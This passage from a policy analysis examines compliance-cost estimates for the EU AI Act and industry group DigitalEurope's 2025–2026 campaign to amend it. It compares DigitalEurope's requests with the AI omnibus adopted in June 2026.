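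In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson call a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, published a much higher estimate than the study's. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, added that the Act would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and cost a small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000.

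CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the Center had probably applied the 17% to all AI investment expected between 2021 and 2025, although the main duties fall only on high-risk systems. It said the Center had also ignored what companies do anyway, such as checking that a system is accurate, and called the resulting figure grossly exaggerated. CEPS suspected that the €400,000 was the sum of two of its own numbers, €330,000 for setting up a new quality management system (the top of its range) and €71,400 for a year's maintenance. A company that already has such a system would not pay the full set-up cost.

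Both of the Center's economy-wide figures appeared again in Bonefeld-Dahl's March 2026 article. The €31 billion figure is in the headline, which the magazine may have chosen, and isn't explained in the text. In the text, Bonefeld-Dahl warns that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20%, while putting the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year.

Even the €3.3 billion may be too high as an annual figure. If CEPS was right about the Center's method, 17% of all AI investment over five years comes to just over €30 billion. The cost for a tenth of that investment would be just over €3 billion, also over five years. DigitalEurope may therefore have mistaken a five-year total for a yearly cost.

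The study's estimate may also have been too low. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, questioned the 10% assumption because the draft Act defined high-risk systems so broadly. The study also came before Parliament and the Council added the duties for general-purpose models. CEPS accepted that the final Act could cost more or less than it had estimated.

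The joint statement puts the cost for one small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year after that. The signatories attribute the €319,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, while Bonefeld-Dahl attributes an almost identical figure to the CEPS study, a separate document. The amount is near the top of CEPS's range for a new quality management system, so it probably applies to a firm that doesn't already have one.

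The statement's higher figure, €600,000, comes from a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association, an industry group. Bonefeld-Dahl's notes break it down into €300,000 of annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Most of that recurs every year, yet she and the joint statement present the €600,000 as an initial cost. She then adds a further cost of up to €150,000 a year, which probably counts some of the same spending twice. Makers of medical devices often already have to pay an outside body under the device law, so not all of their certification cost comes from the AI Act.

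### Costs that the totals miss

Compliance costs can still do real damage, and some of it would not appear in a survey of compliance spending, because a firm that abandons a product spends almost nothing on compliance. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept stopping at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up the project after looking at the documentation, testing and monitoring that the AI Act would require. She doesn't name the company, so readers can't check whether it read the law correctly.

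Small firms also have good reason to complain. Much of the cost of a quality system or a legal opinion is the same however many products a company sells, and the Stoiber Group found that information duties generally burden smaller businesses more. CEPS objected to the Center's figures but agreed that the costs in its own estimates were significant for small and medium-sized firms.

Duplicated duties are the easiest to criticise because removing them need not weaken any protection. *The Executive Brief* gives the example of a Dutch bank subject to five partly overlapping sets of cybersecurity rules, with different forms, thresholds and deadlines. Under the EU's law for the financial sector alone, one serious incident can require up to 16 notifications, each with as many as 105 pieces of data. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies with high-risk systems struggle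 to get the information they need to comply with the AI Act, particularly when they build on open-source models. It recommends clarifying the rules and resolving the overlaps, which it distinguishes from deregulation.

Better figures would help both DigitalEurope and its critics. Draghi noted that Parliament and Council have no method for costing their own amendments, and that companies and trade associations often provide estimates instead, which are hard to compare. A study for the European Economic and Social Committee (2025), an EU advisory body, found that the EU relies too heavily on forecasts made before a law applies. It proposed an index to track actual compliance costs and differences between countries.

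The Stoiber Group's work suggests that estimating the cost of individual duties is more useful than estimating a grand total. Ten information duties accounted for more than 77% of the burden the consultants measured. The group expected that one change, easier electronic invoicing between companies, would save €18.8 billion a year.

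## The campaign to amend the AI Act, 2025 to 2026

DigitalEurope says its campaign to simplify the AI Act began in early 2025, about half a year after the Act entered into force. At that time, the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as sorting job applicants, and from August 2027 for regulated products. On 4 June 2025 the association published a list of changes it wanted to the Act, and a year later the AI omnibus made a few of them.

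### The requests of June 2025

DigitalEurope's most far-reaching request was to move all the products in Section A of Annex I, such as machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, to Section B, so that the Commission would write AI requirements into each product law "when necessary". It argued that these industries already had working systems of standards and checks, and that notified bodies, the outside organisations that certify products, were short of capacity. Only about 20 of the 44 that certify medical devices planned to seek the extra authorisation to assess AI. DigitalEurope also wanted a guarantee that no product law could demand more than the AI Act does, which would set a maximum for the requirements but no minimum.

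DigitalEurope proposed that each high-risk requirement should start 12 months after the relevant harmonised standard came out. The standards were officially due in August 2025, but the people drafting them thought the full set might not be ready before December 2026. Companies had a fair complaint about the timing, as the 2023 interviews had suggested. But the proposal had no end date, so each requirement would have been delayed for as long as its standard was. DigitalEurope also wanted to delete the Commission's power to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, which was the obvious remedy for such delays.

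The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. DigitalEurope wanted the same treatment for general-purpose AI models, except for some copyright duties, because it feared that companies would withdraw older models rather than pay to make them comply.

Several other requests would have removed paperwork or oversight:

- **Registration.** Providers must enter AI systems for certain sensitive uses in an EU database, even when they conclude that a system is not high-risk. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the database, partly because a list of sensitive systems could help attackers. Abolition would also have made it harder for the public to find out which systems are in use.
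- **Fundamental rights assessments.** Public bodies and some companies, such as lenders, must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it. DigitalEurope wanted the GDPR's data protection assessment to replace this, though it acknowledged that the first covers the whole system and the second only the processing of personal data.
- **Source code.** Authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code as a last resort, when tests and documents have not settled whether it complies. DigitalEurope wanted to end this access because the code could leak.
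- **Monitoring.** The Commission was to prescribe a template for the plans companies use to monitor their systems after sale. DigitalEurope wanted companies to design their own.

Other requests would have strengthened supervision at EU level and made it more uniform, but not necessarily stricter. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, writes guidance, interprets the rules and investigates breaches. DigitalEurope saw a conflict of interest in combining these roles and wanted an independent office with supervisory powers across the EU. It also wanted an Industry Advisory Council that the office would have to consult, and wanted to end national authorities' power to demand extra measures when a compliant system still poses a risk.

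### What had changed since the manifesto

Some of these requests repeated the 2023 manifesto, such as the one to give companies that completed a sandbox a presumption of conformity. A stronger AI Office and weaker national powers fit DigitalEurope's call for one set of digital rules, and fewer registrations fit its call for less reporting.

The Annex I request fits the manifesto less well, because it would have spread AI requirements across a dozen product laws, and the manifesto had complained of tangled rules. DigitalEurope answered that the requirements would match because the AI Act would still set their content. The association had already warned in November 2023 that the Act fit poorly with sector laws.

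Its view of the Act as a whole had changed more. In October 2023 DigitalEurope's *AI Act trilogues* (2023) had called the association "a strong supporter" of the draft's overall objectives, and the manifesto had called for the CE mark to cover digital services. In February 2026 DigitalEurope reversed its position on the mark. *AI omnibus* (2026) proposed deleting it for high-risk AI, arguing that it was designed for physical products, not software.

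### One robot under three versions of the law

The Annex I dispute was about products such as a factory robot arm that uses a camera and a machine-learning system to detect people and stop before it hits them. The EU's machinery law requires an outside check of safety parts that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. If the robot's system can change its own behaviour, it is high-risk under the AI Act.

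Under Section A, the maker must meet both the machinery law's requirements, such as reliable controls, and the AI Act's requirements on matters such as training data, logging and human oversight. DigitalEurope's *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics of the merger, describes this as two separate conformity assessments that "cannot be merged into one". But it later explains that, under the Act, the maker follows the machinery procedure and includes the AI requirements in it, and that one notified body may cover both.

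The remaining difficulties are narrower. A notified body must first show that it is competent to assess AI, and most have not done so. The two laws also partly overlap and define terms such as "safety component" slightly differently.

Under Section B as originally enacted in 2024, the robot's maker follows only the machinery law. The AI Act's requirements apply to the robot once the Commission adds them to that law, and the Act set no deadline for doing so.

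The law adopted in June 2026 lies between the two. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moves machinery to Section B but requires the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery law. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and must keep protection at a consistent level. They must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date as for the products left in Section A. Until machinery standards cover AI, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards. The robot's maker therefore has one law to follow, but it still needs the outside check and probably has much the same work to do.

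Two differences could matter to people who work beside the robot. If the Commission misses its deadline, only the machinery law's existing requirements will apply to the robot, whereas the AI Act will apply to products in Section A regardless. The AI Act's duties for employers who use high-risk systems, including the duty to inform workers beforehand, also no longer cover the robot. The Commission does not have to carry these duties over, although other EU law on safety at work may provide some of the same protection.

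### Draghi's speech and the Commission's proposal

Pressure for a delay grew during 2025. In July, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025).

On 16 September, a year after his report, Draghi gave a speech in Brussels. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said the Act's first rules had "landed without major complications", but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also thought enforcement should rely more on assessment after the fact. His 2024 report had proposed regular reviews of the AI rules but no pause. His condition differed from DigitalEurope's, which depended on standards. It would be hard to meet, because duties that don't yet apply produce little evidence about their drawbacks.

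The Commission proposed the AI omnibus on 19 November 2025. The high-risk duties would start by December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products, or earlier if the Commission judged that standards and other support were ready. The proposal would also drop registration for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk, and replace the compulsory monitoring template with guidance. It would not move any products to Section B.

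DigitalEurope (2025) welcomed the delay the same day and asked for a better fit with product law. It saw an opportunity to assess whether the laws on medical devices and machinery had "any concrete gaps" on AI. That wording, like "when necessary" in June, left open whether some products would need any new AI requirements.

A month later, in a package of health laws on 16 December, the Commission proposed moving medical devices to Section B, which was part of what DigitalEurope wanted. DigitalEurope called this a "critical turning point" and argued that the same logic applied to machinery and radio equipment.

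### Separating the delay from the reform

In February 2026 DigitalEurope asked Parliament and Council to split the omnibus, passing the delay quickly as a separate law and taking more time over the rest. The first high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August, and DigitalEurope's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) warned that lawmakers would avoid substantial amendments for fear of missing that date. EU laws had taken about 20 months on average in the previous term, and the AI Act had taken 39.

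DigitalEurope now requested a delay to fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028, instead of dates tied to the standards. Fixed dates gave companies more certainty and removed the risk of an endless wait. Splitting the law would also have strengthened industry's position, because companies would already have had their delay when bargaining over the rest began.

The joint statement of 12 March repeated the requests for a split and for moving regulated products to Section B. As a precedent, it cited the postponement of corporate sustainability rules, which the Commission proposed in February 2025 and Parliament approved on 3 April 2025. Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry calls for greater flexibility in revision of AI Act* reported that 45 associations were behind the statement, and DigitalEurope counted 48 by April.

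Lawmakers kept the package together but still backed substantial amendments, which DigitalEurope had feared urgency would prevent. On 26 March, less than six weeks after DigitalEurope's warning, Parliament voted for the full Annex I merger. It also adopted the ceiling DigitalEurope wanted, so that product rules could not go beyond the AI Act.

### Objections to the merger

The vote worried trade unions, certifiers, consumer groups and parts of the Commission. DigitalEurope set out their objections and its replies on 9 April, shortly before the final negotiations.

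The German Trade Union Confederation had written to the country's labour minister on 23 March, warning that the merger would remove protections for people who work alongside machines. DigitalEurope replied that every high-risk obligation would remain and only the procedure would change. That was a firmer promise than it had made in 2025, but it was not quite right, because Section B removes employers' duties as well as manufacturers'.

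TÜV AI.Lab, owned by German testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A had no AI-specific requirements. The TIC Council, a trade body for testing and certification firms, predicted a regulatory vacuum of five to ten years while the EU filled the gaps. DigitalEurope answered that the finding described the law before the merger, and that the Commission could add requirements through delegated acts, which are faster than new legislation. It called any further delay "negligible" in practice but gave no timetable to support this.

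DigitalEurope also pointed out that certifiers earn money from compulsory outside checks. But its own members would save money if fewer checks were required, so neither side's financial interest shows which is right. The final law addressed the certifiers' objection fairly well for machinery by setting a deadline.

On 7 April, 32 organisations published an open letter about a "structural gap" in the protection of consumers, patients and fundamental rights. They included the consumer federation BEUC, the digital-rights groups EDRi and CDT Europe, and European associations of doctors and hospitals. DigitalEurope replied that no product would leave the Act's scope, and that medical devices already undergo clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. This is a good answer on physical safety but a weaker one on discrimination, because a device can be safe for the average patient and still work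 badly for a minority that was rare in its training data. The AI Act's data rules address that problem directly, so protection against it would depend largely on how fully the Commission copied them into the device law.

DigitalEurope's best argument on medical devices was that the AI Act and the device law use conflicting concepts. The AI Act requires makers to reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, while the device law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. A maker may also have to decide whether a software update is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and a "significant change" under the device law, which could cause real confusion. The conflict over risk is smaller than DigitalEurope suggests, since the AI Act also allows residual risks that are judged acceptable.

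The Commission's AI Office considered the merger unnecessary because the Act already lets makers combine the two sets of documents and checks. DigitalEurope responded that combining procedures does not remove duplicated requirements, and that a company allowed to certify its own product would lose that option if AI standards were missing. The Commission's position was awkward because it had itself proposed Section B for medical devices.

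DigitalEurope answered the charge that the campaign was deregulation under another name by saying that it wanted one procedure with the same protection. That describes the Annex I request reasonably well, at least in its 2026 form, but not the requests to abolish the database or end access to source code, which would have removed safeguards outright. In its reply, DigitalEurope also presented the €31 billion estimate as the cost of having two procedures, although the Center for Data Innovation had estimated the cost of the whole Act.

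### What the law granted

Negotiators reached a deal overnight on 6–7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, according to MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026). The first high-risk duties would have started six days later.

| DigitalEurope's request | Law as adopted |
|---|---|
| Move all Section A products to Section B | Machinery only |
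| Start high-risk duties 12 months after standards | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| Delete common specifications | No |
| Spare existing general-purpose models | No |
| End registration | No, but a shorter form for systems judged not high-risk |
| Replace fundamental rights assessments | No, but users can reuse parts of a data protection assessment |
| End access to source code | No; the AI Office can use this power too |
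| End the compulsory monitoring template | Yes; the Commission will publish a voluntary one |
| Presumption of conformity after a sandbox | No |
| Make the AI Office independent | No, but it has more powers |

If the last standards arrive by the end of 2026, companies with listed uses will have almost the full year that DigitalEurope wanted. But in February the association expected some standards to arrive only in 2027.

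Industry gained more than the table shows, because lawmakers also reduced overlap in other ways. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law in Section A already gives equal or better protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duty in the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already certify products may assess AI while they apply for authorisation, but they must apply within 18 months.

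The exemption for existing systems is clearer too. A company that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can keep selling identical units afterwards. DigitalEurope wanted this rule in the articles of the law, but it stayed in the preamble, which carries less legal weight.

The amendments also tightened some rules. From 2 December 2026, the law bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office became the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. It can inspect premises and impose fines. DigitalEurope got more supervision at EU level, but without the independence it had wanted as a safeguard.

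BEUC criticised the deal for removing "critical AI systems from the rules" and for allowing delegated acts that could weaken safeguards later. It welcomed the return of the registration duty that the Commission had proposed to drop, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Both judgements are reasonable. The text bars the Commission from lowering the overall level of protection, but the Commission will decide what counts as equivalent protection.

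It is hard to say how much of this DigitalEurope caused. The machinery move matches a request DigitalEurope had made for a year, and it led the joint statement. But governments with large machinery industries had their own reasons to act, and BISI's *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, a think-tank analysis, attributes the omnibus to pressure from member states led by Germany and France. In April, DigitalEurope itself mentioned support from several economy ministries and a German proposal to let sector rules override the AI Act.

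### From the May deal to the autumn

Bonefeld-Dahl summed up the deal as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0" in DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement of 7 May. She welcomed the outcome for machinery but said that lawmakers had "dropped the ball" on medical devices and connected equipment. The statement claimed that the deal would save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. The saving will almost certainly be much smaller, because that figure covers the whole cost of complying and the Commission must write similar requirements into the machinery law.

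By autumn DigitalEurope was concentrating on the other half of the Commission's November 2025 package, the digital omnibus on data, privacy and cybersecurity law. In February it had called that proposal "largely an administrative clean-up" (*Digital omnibus*, 2026). On its campaign page, *Digital Omnibus*, DigitalEurope asks for voluntary data sharing between companies by default, a single EU platform for reporting cyber incidents, and clear permission under the GDPR for companies to train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest". In November its home page carried a joint industry statement against rushing "weak solutions", much the same warning as in February.

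The Commission is also planning a digital fitness check, a review of the combined effect of EU digital laws, which could reopen parts of the AI Act that the omnibus left unchanged. In a February press release, DigitalEurope warned against putting off reform to a "vague future fitness check", because companies were making investment decisions now. But in a position paper published the same day, it cited the coming check as a reason to delete the CE mark for high-risk AI.
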